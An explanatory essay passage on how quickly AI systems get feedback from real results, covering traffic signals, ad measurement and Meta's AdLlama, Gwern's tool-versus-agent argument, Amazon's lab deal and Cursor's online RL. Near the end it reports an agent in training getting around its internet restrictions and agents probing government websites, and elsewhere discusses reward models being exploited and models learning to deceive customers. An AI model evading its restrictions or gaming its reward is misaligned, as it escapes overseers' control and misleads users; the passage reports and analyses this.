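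A report after a few weeks can therefore be wrong about a single junction. The average over Boston's 114 junctions is much more reliable, unless something such as mild weather affected them all. The choice of junctions may also exaggerate the benefit. Green Light selects those with the largest predicted improvement, and a junction that has just had an unusually bad month will probably do better the next month even if the city changes nothing.

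According to Google Research's summary of a study of more than 9,900 junctions in ten cities, many changes to signals' cycle times increased delay. Engineers therefore can't assume that a sensible change will help.

Drivers also change their routes when a road improves. Suppose 2,000 drivers choose between two parallel streets, and each street takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. They split evenly, so every trip takes 20 minutes. The city then retimes the signals on one street, which takes two minutes off that route. Drivers switch to it until it has 1,100 cars and the other has 900. At that point, both routes take 19 minutes.

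Measurements on the retimed street alone would show a saving of one minute instead of two. If the city used the other street as a comparison, it would conclude that the new timing had achieved nothing, because both streets improved equally. Sim2Signal doesn't test for this, since it gives both simulators the same traffic demand.

A better experiment would alternate the old and new timings in randomly chosen weeks and measure delay across the whole neighbourhood. Switching would be easy, because installing a new timing takes only a few minutes. But drivers may need months to settle into new routes, so each timing might have to run for much longer than a week.

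## Can AI marketing systems tell what worked?

Online advertisers can count clicks within seconds, while a city needs weeks to find out whether a new signal timing has helped. Advertisers can also show different versions to different people at random, which a city can't do with its roads. Advertising should therefore be one of the easiest fields in which to connect AI decisions to results. AI has learned from past clicks to write advertisements that get more clicks. Telling whether an advertisement makes people buy more is much harder, because purchases vary so much and many buyers would have bought anyway.

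### From an advertisement to a click

Suppose an online shop wants to sell more running shoes. A language model drafts the text for several advertisements, and the shop picks a few. When someone the shop wants to reach opens Facebook, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers trying to reach that person. The winner depends on the advertisers' bids and on a prediction of how the person will respond to each advertisement (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*).

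In a simplified version, the shoe shop will pay $20 for a purchase, and the platform estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that showing the advertisement will lead to one. Showing it is therefore worth 2 cents. A bank will pay $100 for a new customer, but the estimated chance is only 1 in 10,000, so showing its advertisement is worth 1 cent, and the platform shows the shoe shop's instead.

The platform then records whether the person clicks and, if it can, whether they buy. It uses these results to improve its predictions and shows the more successful texts more often. If it adjusts too quickly, it will react to luck. After 1,000 views each, two texts with the same true click rate of 3 per cent will differ by nine or more clicks about a quarter of the time.

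### A language model trained on clicks

The language model can also learn from results to write better texts. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for a tool that suggests variations on an advertiser's text. Meta had trained the tool's earlier model to imitate examples of rewritten advertisements, and it trained the new one, AdLlama, on past click rates as well.

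During training, a model writes far more texts than anyone could show to real people. The researchers therefore first built a reward model, a program that predicts which texts will get more clicks. Advertisers had often tried several human-written texts in the same advertisement, with the same picture and the same intended audience. This gave the researchers about 7 million pairs of texts, each with at least 2,000 views. The reward model gives each text a score r, and the probability that text 1 has the higher click rate is

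P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the leader's chance to 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed winners as probable as possible.

The reward model picked the winner in only 57 per cent of new pairs, partly because the data are noisy. When two texts get 2,000 views each, one with a true click rate of 3.2 per cent will do worse than one with a rate of 3.0 per cent more than a third of the time, so even a perfect judge of advertisements would often seem wrong.

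The researchers then used reinforcement learning. The language model wrote texts, the reward model scored them, and training changed the language model to increase

score − β × (change from the original model) − α × (length of the text)

β and α set the sizes of the two penalties. The first keeps the model close to its starting version, and the second counteracts a tendency to write long texts. Training reliably raised the scores, but after a certain point the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. This is Goodhart's law again, with the reward model as the proxy. The researchers therefore chose a version of the model from before the texts got worse, using a second reward model and a small number of human judgements.

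In a ten-week test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model, and they created about 640,000 ad variations. Click rates were 6.7 per cent higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3 per cent of views compared with 3.1 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.7 to 13 per cent, so AdLlama probably helped, but the benefit could be very small.

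Advertisers with AdLlama also created more variations, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, but they did not create more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The added variations also gave Facebook more texts to choose from, which may account for some of the extra clicks.

The test measured clicks, not purchases or profit. Jiang and colleagues say clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare and noisy to train on easily. They still call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That is true only if the additional clicks led to purchases about as often as the others did. An ad that exaggerates a discount could attract more clicks without increasing sales. Rewarding the model for sales would bring the measure closer to the advertisers' goal, but it might also teach the model to deceive customers.

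AdLlama was trained on one batch of old data, and the results of its own texts weren't used to train it further, so it wasn't yet a closed-loop system either.

### Why are sales harder to learn from?

The number of people an advertiser needs in each group of an A/B test is roughly

n = 16σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between people and δ is the difference the advertiser wants to detect. This is the formula for the traffic signals, with 2 × 2.8² rounded up to 16.

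For a 3 per cent click rate, σ² is 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029. A 5 per cent rise in that rate is 0.0015, so the test needs about 207,000 people per group. For sales, suppose customers spend an average of $7 each over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75 because most buy nothing and a few spend hundreds of dollars. A 5 per cent rise is 35 cents, and detecting it takes about 735,000 people per group.

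The gap is much larger when a system has to choose between two advertisements that both work. Suppose one raises sales by 5 per cent and the other by 5.5 per cent. The second is a tenth more effective, but the difference is only 3.5 cents per person.

| What the test has to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| A click rate of 3.15% instead of 3% | 207,000 |
| A click rate of 3.3% instead of 3% | 52,000 |
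| Sales 5% higher than without the advertisement | 735,000 |
| Sales 5.5% higher instead of 5% higher | 73 million |

A system that learns from clicks can therefore compare many texts in the time it would take to compare two by their sales. No ordinary shop could show an advertisement to 73 million people twice over. A platform might reach that many by combining tests from many advertisers, since more than 3.5 billion people use Meta's apps every day, according to Bizcommunity's *Warc* (2026). The platform could then learn which kinds of text sell best on average, but the shoe shop still wouldn't know whether its own advertisement had worked.

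Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 field experiments with large US retailers and brokerages, covering $2.8 million of online advertising. Although most of the experiments reached millions of customers, the typical 95 per cent confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. A campaign with an estimated return of 25 per cent could therefore have done anything from losing a quarter of the money to gaining three-quarters.

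*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), an earlier version of the article, reports that only three of the 25 experiments were large enough to distinguish reliably between a 50 per cent return and breaking even. The typical retail experiment would have needed to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10 per cent return from breaking even.

These campaigns ran between 2007 and 2011, and tests have grown since. Burtch and colleagues examined 3,204 of Meta's tests from 2025 that compared people who could see a campaign with people who couldn't. The tests averaged about 4.8 million people each. But such a test counts everyone, including people who never saw the advertisement. If only a quarter of the people who could see it did, the average effect is a quarter as large as if all of them had, and the test needs 16 times as many people to detect it.

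Lewis and Rao also warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. A new company that gets hardly any customers from other sources can reasonably credit most of its sales to its advertising, so its sales data has much less noise.

### Buyers who would have bought anyway

The easiest way to measure an advertisement's effect is to compare people who saw it with people who didn't. This comparison gives very inaccurate results when a platform chooses viewers because they are likely to buy.

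Suppose it costs half a cent to show the shoe advertisement to one person, and each sale brings a profit of $30. The advertisement breaks even if it causes one extra sale per 6,000 viewers. Suppose also that, without any advertising, 5.5 per cent of the people the platform selects as viewers would buy the shoes, compared with 5 per cent of other people. Comparing the two groups would then show one extra sale per 200 viewers even if the advertisement did nothing, an error 30 times the break-even effect. Lewis and Rao give a similar example with a larger difference between the groups, in which the error is 600 times the break-even effect.

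In 2008, the president of comScore, a company that supplies audience data, recommended this kind of comparison and reported a 300 per cent improvement from it. Another common method, last-touch attribution, credits each purchase to the last advertisement the buyer encountered. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, checked such methods against randomised experiments on Facebook and found that they often greatly overstated the effect of advertising.

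eBay found an extreme case in 2012, when it stopped paying for search advertisements that appeared when people typed its name. Almost all of the people who would have clicked on them reached eBay through the free search results instead.

An AI system that learns from credited purchases has the same problem. It can raise its score by finding people who already have the shoes in their online basket, because they are the most likely to buy soon. The feedback is quick and plentiful, but it rewards the system for predicting sales, whether or not the system causes them.

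A shop can test whether its shoe advertisement increased sales by withholding it from some people at random. Meta calls this a Lift test. The auction runs as usual for everyone, but if the shoe advertisement wins for someone in the control group, the platform shows that person the next-best advertisement. The shop then compares all purchases in the two groups, including those by people who never clicked. Random assignment removes the bias, but purchases still vary by chance, so the test needs a very large number of people.

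Some purchases also come weeks later. Suppose an advertisement adds 35 cents per person in the first two weeks and another 10 cents over the next six. Waiting eight weeks captures the full 45 cents but adds six weeks of unrelated purchases. If sales in different weeks are independent, the standard deviation doubles to $150 and the test needs about 1.8 million people per group instead of 735,000.

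Connecting a purchase with an advertisement has also become harder. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) says that a privacy change Apple made in April 2021 removed most of the device identifiers Meta had used to follow people from an advertisement to a purchase. Meta now relies more on models to estimate the missing connections, so part of the feedback is predicted rather than observed.

### When each version reaches different people

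An A/B test of two advertisements can still show them to different kinds of people. The platform randomly makes each person eligible to see one version, but its delivery software then chooses which eligible people actually see it, and it chooses differently for each version. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, give the example of a landscaper deciding whether to promote gardens as beautiful or as good for the environment. The software may show the environmental advertisement mainly to people who care about nature, and they may like any advertisement from this landscaper. The table adds invented numbers to this example.

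| Advertisement | Click rate, nature lovers | Click rate, others | Nature lovers among viewers | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 6% | 2% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Environment | 5% | 1% | 80% | 4.2% |

The beauty advertisement does better with both kinds of people, but the environmental one wins the test because more nature lovers saw it. If the landscaper then puts the environmental message on a billboard, where the software can't choose the audience, it will do worse than the beauty message would have.

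Braun and Schwartz observed divergent delivery in recruitment advertisements they tested on Facebook for the City of Detroit in 2018. Women made up 52.2 per cent of the people who saw advertisements for domestic violence officers, but 47.4 per cent of those who saw advertisements with a male patrol officer. An advertiser could correct for these small differences, but not for the thousands of other details that the software uses and the platform doesn't report.

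Withholding each advertisement from some people gives the landscaper a valid estimate of how well that advertisement works on its own audience, but the two audiences still differ, so this doesn't solve the problem either.

Burtch and colleagues, several of whom work for Meta, confirmed the pattern in 181,890 A/B tests. They compared the audiences for the two versions on 86 characteristics. In 22 per cent of the comparisons, the averages differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. In Lift tests, where the control group goes through the same selection, only 0.16 per cent of the comparisons showed a difference that large.

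They argue that divergent delivery is deliberate and useful. A landscaper who will advertise only on Facebook wants to know which version gets more clicks when Facebook chooses the audience, and the test measures that. This is a good defence of using the test for that decision, but the result doesn't show which message is more persuasive.

Burtch and colleagues also found settings that largely remove the problem. The advertiser asks the platform to reach as many people as possible, rather than to target likely buyers, and fixes the budget, audience and position on the page. Each person sees the advertisement about once. Only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest version of these settings, and the researchers found 17 more by searching two years of records. The audiences in these 20 tests were well balanced.

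Divergent delivery probably affected AdLlama's training too. Jiang and colleagues attribute the differences in click rate within their 7 million pairs of texts to the wording, because nothing else in the advertisement changed. But the data came from a Meta feature that automatically tests and optimises the texts, so the two texts in a pair may have reached different people. In that case, the reward model partly learned which texts Facebook shows to people who click a lot. The AdLlama test is still a valid comparison of the two tools, because Meta assigned them to advertisers at random.

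### How much do the platforms automate?

According to Rijo, an advertiser using Meta's automated campaigns, called Advantage+, provides a goal, a budget, a country and some pictures and text. The software then decides who sees which version, where it appears and how much to bid. A campaign counts as fully automated only if the software controls the budget, the audience and the placement, so excluding even one placement disqualifies it.

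Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation* (2026) describes Mark Zuckerberg's aim that a business should need to enter only a credit card number and a goal. Meta reportedly said this could happen by the end of 2026. In June it announced a set of tools that would require only context and guidance from advertisers, according to Hale's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026).

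By October, Meta was offering more help with the work but had not taken over all of it. It was still testing improved conversational guidance for advertisers (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*). Another new tool produces different versions of a video, but marketers use it to adjust the sound, length, captions and ending (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools*).

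Advertisers have accepted automated ad delivery more readily than automated ad copy and images. One agency told Marketing Brew that Advantage+ accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of its spending on Meta, though it complained that the software put too much money into poor placements. The founder of another agency said Meta's creative tools consistently did worse than the AI tools he already used. A director at a third had not found a client willing to automate the creative work, because brands want to control how they look.

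Meta's own evidence is more favourable. When it launched automated shopping campaigns in 2022, it reported a 12 per cent lower cost per purchase across 15 A/B tests. But Meta's A/B tests count purchases that the platform can link to an advertisement, not the extra purchases the advertisement caused. If these 15 tests did the same, some of the improvement may have come from showing advertisements to people who were already about to buy. Older shopping campaigns let a business limit its spending on existing customers, many of whom would buy anyway, but Rijo reports that the new structure has no equivalent.

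Few independent randomised tests of fully automated campaigns exist, so most of the outside evidence is agencies' opinions. These opinions are weak evidence in either direction, because an agency usually judges a campaign by the same credited purchases as the platform and may lose work if automation succeeds.

Full automation also makes it harder to find out why an advertisement worked. To compare two texts, Burtch and colleagues recommend settings that include a fixed placement and a goal of reaching many people. An Advantage+ campaign must let the software choose the placement and must aim for sales, app installations or new leads, so an advertiser can't run this kind of test within a fully automated campaign.

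### Who benefits from a favourable result?

Meta sells advertisements and supplies most of the measurements of how well they worked. Bizcommunity reports that Meta's advertising business brought in $196 billion in 2025 and that the research company WARC expects $240 billion in 2026. If the purchases credited to advertising overstate its effect, businesses will tend to buy more of it. Braun and Schwartz add that platforms have little reason to show both versions of an ad in a test to the same mix of people, because the platform and the advertiser earn more when each version is shown to the audience it suits best.

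Some of the evidence points the other way. Meta offers Lift tests, which can show that a campaign achieved nothing, and its researchers published the data on divergent delivery. Lewis and Rao did much of their work at Yahoo and were at Google and Microsoft when they released the 2013 version. All three companies sold advertising. The bias is more likely to come from which measurement advertisers see every day than from falsified experiments. A table of clicks and credited purchases is free and updates constantly. A Lift test takes weeks, requires withholding the ad from possible customers, and often produces an uncertain result.

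Advertisers don't always use good evidence when they have it. Rao and Simonov found that 72 per cent of the firms they studied had changed their advertising sharply enough for someone to estimate its effect. But firms whose advertisements worked well were no more likely to keep advertising than firms whose advertisements didn't. Rao and Simonov suggest that the people who manage the advertising may have different interests from the firm. A marketing manager, for example, has little to gain from a test showing that half the budget is wasted.

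## Do commercial incentives shorten the loop from decision to result?

Most companies want to find out quickly whether a new material or product works, though a marketing manager may not want to know what some of the budget achieved. Some companies pay a great deal for faster results. They can buy faster equipment, retrain their AI more often, or let it act without waiting for a person's approval. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that competition will push companies towards removing the person from the process. Two recent commercial projects kept people involved and saved time mainly by cutting the delay between trials.

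### Why an adviser might lose to a system that acts

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that very capable AI could remain a tool. A tool works out which action would best serve a goal and displays it, whereas an agent also takes it. One of his examples was Google Maps, which ranks routes and leaves the driver to choose. Karnofsky thought an advanced AI of this kind could be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

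Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs will lose to agent AIs for two reasons. People are slow, so a company whose AI waits for approval will fall behind one whose AI doesn't. A system that can act can also choose what data to collect, so it will learn faster.

The first reason is Amdahl's law again, with the person as the step that doesn't speed up. Removing the person makes the cycle 1/(1 − h) times faster, where h is the person's share of the cycle time. The table applies this formula to an invented software team, two cases from earlier sections, and Gwern's example of a person who oversees trading software.

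| Cycle | Time people take | Time for everything else | Gain from removing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Half | Half | 2 times |
| A code change | 2 hours to approve it | 5 minutes to write it | 25 times |
| First round of Google and Molecule.one's reactions | At most 2 days | 6 days | At most 1.3 times |
| A new signal timing in Boston | Minutes to install it | A few weeks to measure its effect | Almost none |

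The argument is therefore strong when a computer does the rest of the work, but weak when most of the time is spent taking real-world measurements.

Gwern also argues that people eventually stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players left more of the play to the programs, but still helped a great deal by choosing among the suggested moves. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

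As an AI improves, a human reviewer can start to add more mistakes than they prevent, even if the reviewer gets no worse. Suppose a reviewer catches half of an AI's mistakes and wrongly overrules 2 per cent of its correct decisions. If the AI gets 20 decisions in 100 wrong, the reviewer prevents ten mistakes and adds about 1.6. If the AI gets only two wrong, the reviewer prevents one mistake and adds about two.

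But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern isn't surprised, because a firm that trades in fractions of a second can't have many people checking its decisions. A reviewer who prevented that loss would have been worth having even if he had made hundreds of small mistakes.

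### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's second reason is that an AI can learn from fewer tests if it chooses them itself. Suppose a coating cracks above some temperature between 0 and 1,000°C, and a laboratory wants to know that temperature to within one degree. If the AI chooses each test, it can try 500°C first, then 250°C or 750°C depending on the result, and keep halving the range. This takes ten tests, while testing at random temperatures would take roughly thousands. In general, the number of tests needed for an error of ε grows like log(1/ε) when the learner chooses them and like 1/ε when it doesn't.

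Real savings are much smaller, because measurements are noisy and recipes have many ingredients. The median saving in the materials studies that Adesiji and colleagues reviewed was sixfold, which is still a lot. Gwern adds that records of expert work have large gaps. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system that learns only from their records doesn't learn what to do after one. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to imitate human games. It became better than any human by playing against itself, which took it into positions that the human records didn't contain.

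An AI can choose its data without acting alone. For example, a chemist could run ten temperature tests that the AI asks for. If each test takes a day and ten minutes of the chemist's time to set up, a fully automatic laboratory would get results only slightly sooner. But no person could keep up with a system that makes thousands of choices an hour. The benefit of letting an AI choose its data therefore supports full autonomy mainly where people would be too slow, which is already a reason for autonomy.

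Gwern also argues more formally that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act, in which case it is a tool. The argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and enough time to benefit from its exploration. A hospital can't meet these conditions by letting a new system experiment freely on patients. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. His proof compares the best possible systems, but a company has to choose among those it can afford to build this year.

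Boaz Barak, whose essay with Edelman doubted AI's advantage in long-range planning, has replied to Gwern. He accepts that companies will build agents and that people needn't approve everything, but he expects tools and agents to specialise instead of one replacing the other. He thinks the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a model to predict fixed data, and that turning that model into an agent is a small extra step. He says 99.9 per cent of the computing power behind GPT-3.5, the model in the original ChatGPT, was used for prediction.

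Eric Drexler, whose 2019 report Gwern lists as further reading, goes further and expects narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency.

Barak's figure describes a model from 2022, and AI companies have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning. The figure also measures computing power rather than usefulness, and the last 0.1 per cent turned a text predictor into a product that millions of people wanted. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* explains that the software company Cursor made Composer, a newer coding model, by adding further training and reinforcement learning to an open-source model. The starting model's abilities came from somebody else's training on fixed data, and Cursor spent its own money on teaching the model to act. That fits Barak's account of where capability comes from and Gwern's account of what companies want to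 sell.

### How much money is at stake?

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compares a world of tools with a world of agents. He simulates each economy from 2025 to 2045 under 1,000 sets of assumptions. In the tool world, AI makes people more productive but can't replace them. In the agent world, AI agents count as extra workers, so output is

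Y = K^α × [A(L + ωM)]^(1 − α)

where K is capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, M is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many people's work each agent does. With α at 0.35, as in the report, enough agents to double the effective workforce would raise output by 57 per cent even if capital and technology stayed the same.

The tool economy grows by an average of 2.0 per cent a year and the agent economy by 5.8 per cent. By 2045 the agent economy is 3.55 times as large on average, but a few extreme simulations raise that average considerably. The median growth rate in the agent world is 4.6 per cent, which would make that economy about 1.65 times as large as the tool economy after 20 years.

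These figures give an idea of how large the gains could be, but they are weak evidence that companies will achieve them by removing human approval. Sytsma assumes that agents are safe, that each does at least as much work as a person, and that the economy adopts them without disruption. He calls the agent world's advantage unsurprising, because the size of the human population limits growth in the tool world by design. The simulations also keep the time needed for real-world experiments at its historical level, so they don't test whether agents would shorten it.

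*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies are deliberately building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them.

### Amazon pays for a faster laboratory

On 1 December 2026 Amazon launched a programme to spend up to $100 million on materials research in the robotic laboratories of Lila Sciences, a start-up in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The research will begin with data-centre cooling, cleaner fuels for aircraft and heavy transport, heat-sealable coatings for packaging, and the tiny material flaws that cause errors in quantum computers.

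Amazon's scientists propose the concepts, and Lila's AI picks the experiments for its self-driving laboratories to run, according to Reuters. Geoffrey von Maltzahn, Lila's chief executive, told Reuters that the bottleneck in using AI for scientific discovery is "verification in reality". An AI can propose a thousand coolants in an afternoon, but someone has to test which ones work. Von Maltzahn's company sells verification, so he has a reason to stress its importance. But the Google chemistry project supports his claim, since the AI planned 384 reactions in half an hour and the results took days.

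Reports differ slightly on who owns the results. Reuters' *Amazon taps AI startup Lila Sciences to find new materials* quotes Amazon executive Andy Perkins saying "We'll own the IP". A machine-translated French version, Reuters' *Amazon fait appel à la start-up spécialisée dans l'IA Lila Sciences*, says that Amazon will hold the discoveries through a perpetual licence. An owner can usually stop competitors from using a new coolant, while a licence may only give Amazon the right to use it. Lila receives a share of the revenue only if its scientists drive a discovery.

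Amazon wants to remove the delay between teams. It explains that in ordinary research, one team designs a material and another tests it, and the designers must wait for the results in each round. Lila runs the two steps as one process. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with one day of testing and four days of handing over. Without the hand-overs, the search takes ten days instead of 50. But if the winning material then needs six months of durability tests, the whole project takes about 190 days instead of 230, which is only 1.2 times faster.

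Amazon plans such tests for every project. A coolant has to stay stable in a full-sized data centre, a fuel catalyst has to last, and a packaging coating has to survive handling, moisture and temperature changes. Amazon says it will count a material as a discovery only when it works outside the laboratory. This is a good standard, but it means nobody will know for some time whether the $100 million was well spent. The evidence so far is an earlier trial whose speed and progress impressed Amazon's staff.

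Another Amazon product, Bio Discovery, is designed to reduce the paperwork between drug researchers and outside laboratories. Researchers often have to agree prices and timetables with several laboratories separately. Amazon says that with Bio Discovery, partner laboratories test the most promising antibodies and send the results back for the next round of design. Researchers spend less time arranging tests, but they still have to wait while the laboratories carry them out.

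### A coding model retrained within hours

Cursor gets its results from people who are already using its software to write code, so it doesn't need robots. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company trains the model on these responses. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, its average reward is

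0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent.

The training method estimates how small changes to the current model would affect its reward. This requires users' responses to the current model, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh data. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, which allows Cursor to do this in one and a half to two hours. Jain says most AI companies give users a new model only every few months.

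The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but programmers were interrupted less. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of every 79 and ignore 49 instead of 70.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. GitHub's *The road to better completions* warns that focusing on acceptance rates can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore also optimises its coding assistant for how much accepted text programmers keep. Cursor's full reward accounts for the size of a suggestion, which should reduce the problem.

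In March 2026 Cursor described doing the same for Composer, which carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer, so they use real programmers. Cursor collects users' responses, converts them into rewards, updates the model, tests it for new faults and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

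In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. These improvements are small and the post gives no margins of error, but Cursor has enough users to measure small effects. If half of all edits normally stay, a 2.28 per cent rise is 1.14 percentage points, and the A/B test formula from the advertising section requires about 31,000 edits per group. Molecule.one's laboratory, at 12,000 reactions a week, would need about five weeks to produce the 62,000 results required for two groups.

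Cursor has removed most of the wait between a user's response and a better model, but it still takes two years to find out whether code is any good after two years, and Cursor's measurements don't cover that. More capable models may lengthen the loop. Users currently respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work alone for hours before anyone looks at the result. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work.

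Neither Amazon nor Cursor has removed people from the loop in the way Gwern predicts. Amazon's scientists still decide which problems are worth solving. Cursor relies on its users to evaluate its edits, because only they can tell whether an edit was what they wanted.

### What keeps loops slow?

Automated laboratories are expensive. By October 2025 Lila had raised $550 million and leased about 235,000 square feet in Cambridge, according to The Pharma Letter's *Lila Sciences* (2025). Fierce Biotech's *Flagship's Lila Sciences lands $235M to expand AI-powered autonomous research labs* says part of this money was for new facilities in Boston, San Francisco and London. A $50 million laboratory that lasts five years costs about $27,000 a day, whether or not anyone uses it. Few companies have enough experiments to justify that, so it makes sense to rent time in someone else's laboratory. Amazon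 plans to let other companies run Lila's technology through its cloud service from the second half of 2027.

Companies that share a laboratory may not want to share their results. Lila has promised not to share what it learns from Amazon with other customers. This protects Amazon, but it also slows learning for everyone. If ten companies each had 100 results on similar materials, pooling them would reduce the random error in their estimates by a factor of about 3.2. The law firm Jones Day's *AI Meets The Lab* (2026) lists data ownership, intellectual property and dependence on one supplier's platform among the questions that traditional research partnerships weren't designed to handle.

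Liability gives companies a reason to keep people checking AI decisions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. That mistake cost little, but others can cost much more. If a human check costs $20 and prevents one serious error in every 10,000 decisions, it is worth keeping whenever that error would cost more than $200,000. A company can more easily drop the check for advertising text than for drug doses.

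The law sometimes requires human oversight as well. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety equipment for managing road traffic. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start date as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

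For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't require a person to approve every decision. It comes closest with systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, giving a person the ability to intervene may add little delay.

The Act may do more to slow retraining. A high-risk system that changes substantially needs a new assessment, unless the developer planned the change and documented it in the original assessment. A bank's supplier could therefore update a credit-scoring model every five hours only within limits it had documented in advance. Lila's search for packaging coatings and Cursor's code suggestions don't appear on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

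AI developers also interrupt their own feedback loops. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and use of its most capable models when the work involved tools, a term it defined broadly. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

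Tools connect a language model to results. Without them, a model can write a program but can't run it to see whether it works. The pause therefore shows that an agent its developer can't contain may do no work at all, a drawback that Gwern's speed argument leaves out. This doesn't refute him, since he expects fears of disaster to slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some cases, while the pressure to use them remains.

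### Have companies gained from agents yet?

McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting that AI had any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent.

A firm that began using agents widely in the spring would hardly see the effect in its annual earnings by August, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that agents are unprofitable. The 37 per cent also counts firms with any effect, however small, so it would stay the same if the firms that already benefited were now benefiting twice as much. The figure is based on managers' opinions, and earnings vary from year to year for many reasons. Managers therefore have the same difficulty isolating the contribution of AI as advertisers have isolating the effect of one campaign.

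The survey is better evidence about adoption. Large firms are evidently expanding their use of agents before most can show a profit from them, as one would expect if they fear falling behind. But using agents more widely doesn't necessarily shorten a feedback loop, since an agent might summarise documents all day without ever receiving feedback on whether its summaries helped.

### Which delays can money remove?

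Money is most effective at shortening delays in which nothing is happening to the thing being tested. A sample may be waiting for a free machine, a result may be waiting for someone to read it, or a better model may be waiting for the next release. Amazon is paying Lila to remove the first two delays, and Cursor has nearly eliminated the third.

Some delays last until another party consents. A customer has to agree to share data, a regulator has to finish its review, and a developer has to be convinced that an agent won't escape. A company can spend money on better contracts, evidence or safeguards, but it can't decide by itself when these are good enough.

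A coating that has to last two years in a damp warehouse takes two years to test properly. With more money, a laboratory can test a hundred coatings at once or heat them to speed up the damage, but heating only approximates ordinary use.

Companies also have more reason to shorten loops that are already short. Cursor could run its five-hour cycle about 1,750 times a year, so saving an hour on each cycle would add up. A laboratory can run a six-month durability test only twice a year, so saving an hour on each test is worth almost nothing. Most investment will probably go to fields where feedback is already fast, unless a single result is very valuable, as a better coolant might be to Amazon.

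## Does training on real results keep AI systems on course?

A company that retrains its model every five hours, as Cursor does, can correct mistakes quickly. But every update pushes the model towards whatever scores well, and the score rarely measures exactly what the company wants. Some high scores are due to luck, which better statistics can correct for. A flaw in the measure is more serious, because the model can learn to exploit it.

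### How much of a high score is luck?

Suppose a company builds 100 versions of a chatbot, tests each once and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the version's true quality plus a random error. Both have a standard deviation of 1 point, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen version scores about 3.5 points above average.

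Only half of that is real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for the part of a high score that reflects true quality:

real share = variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of error)
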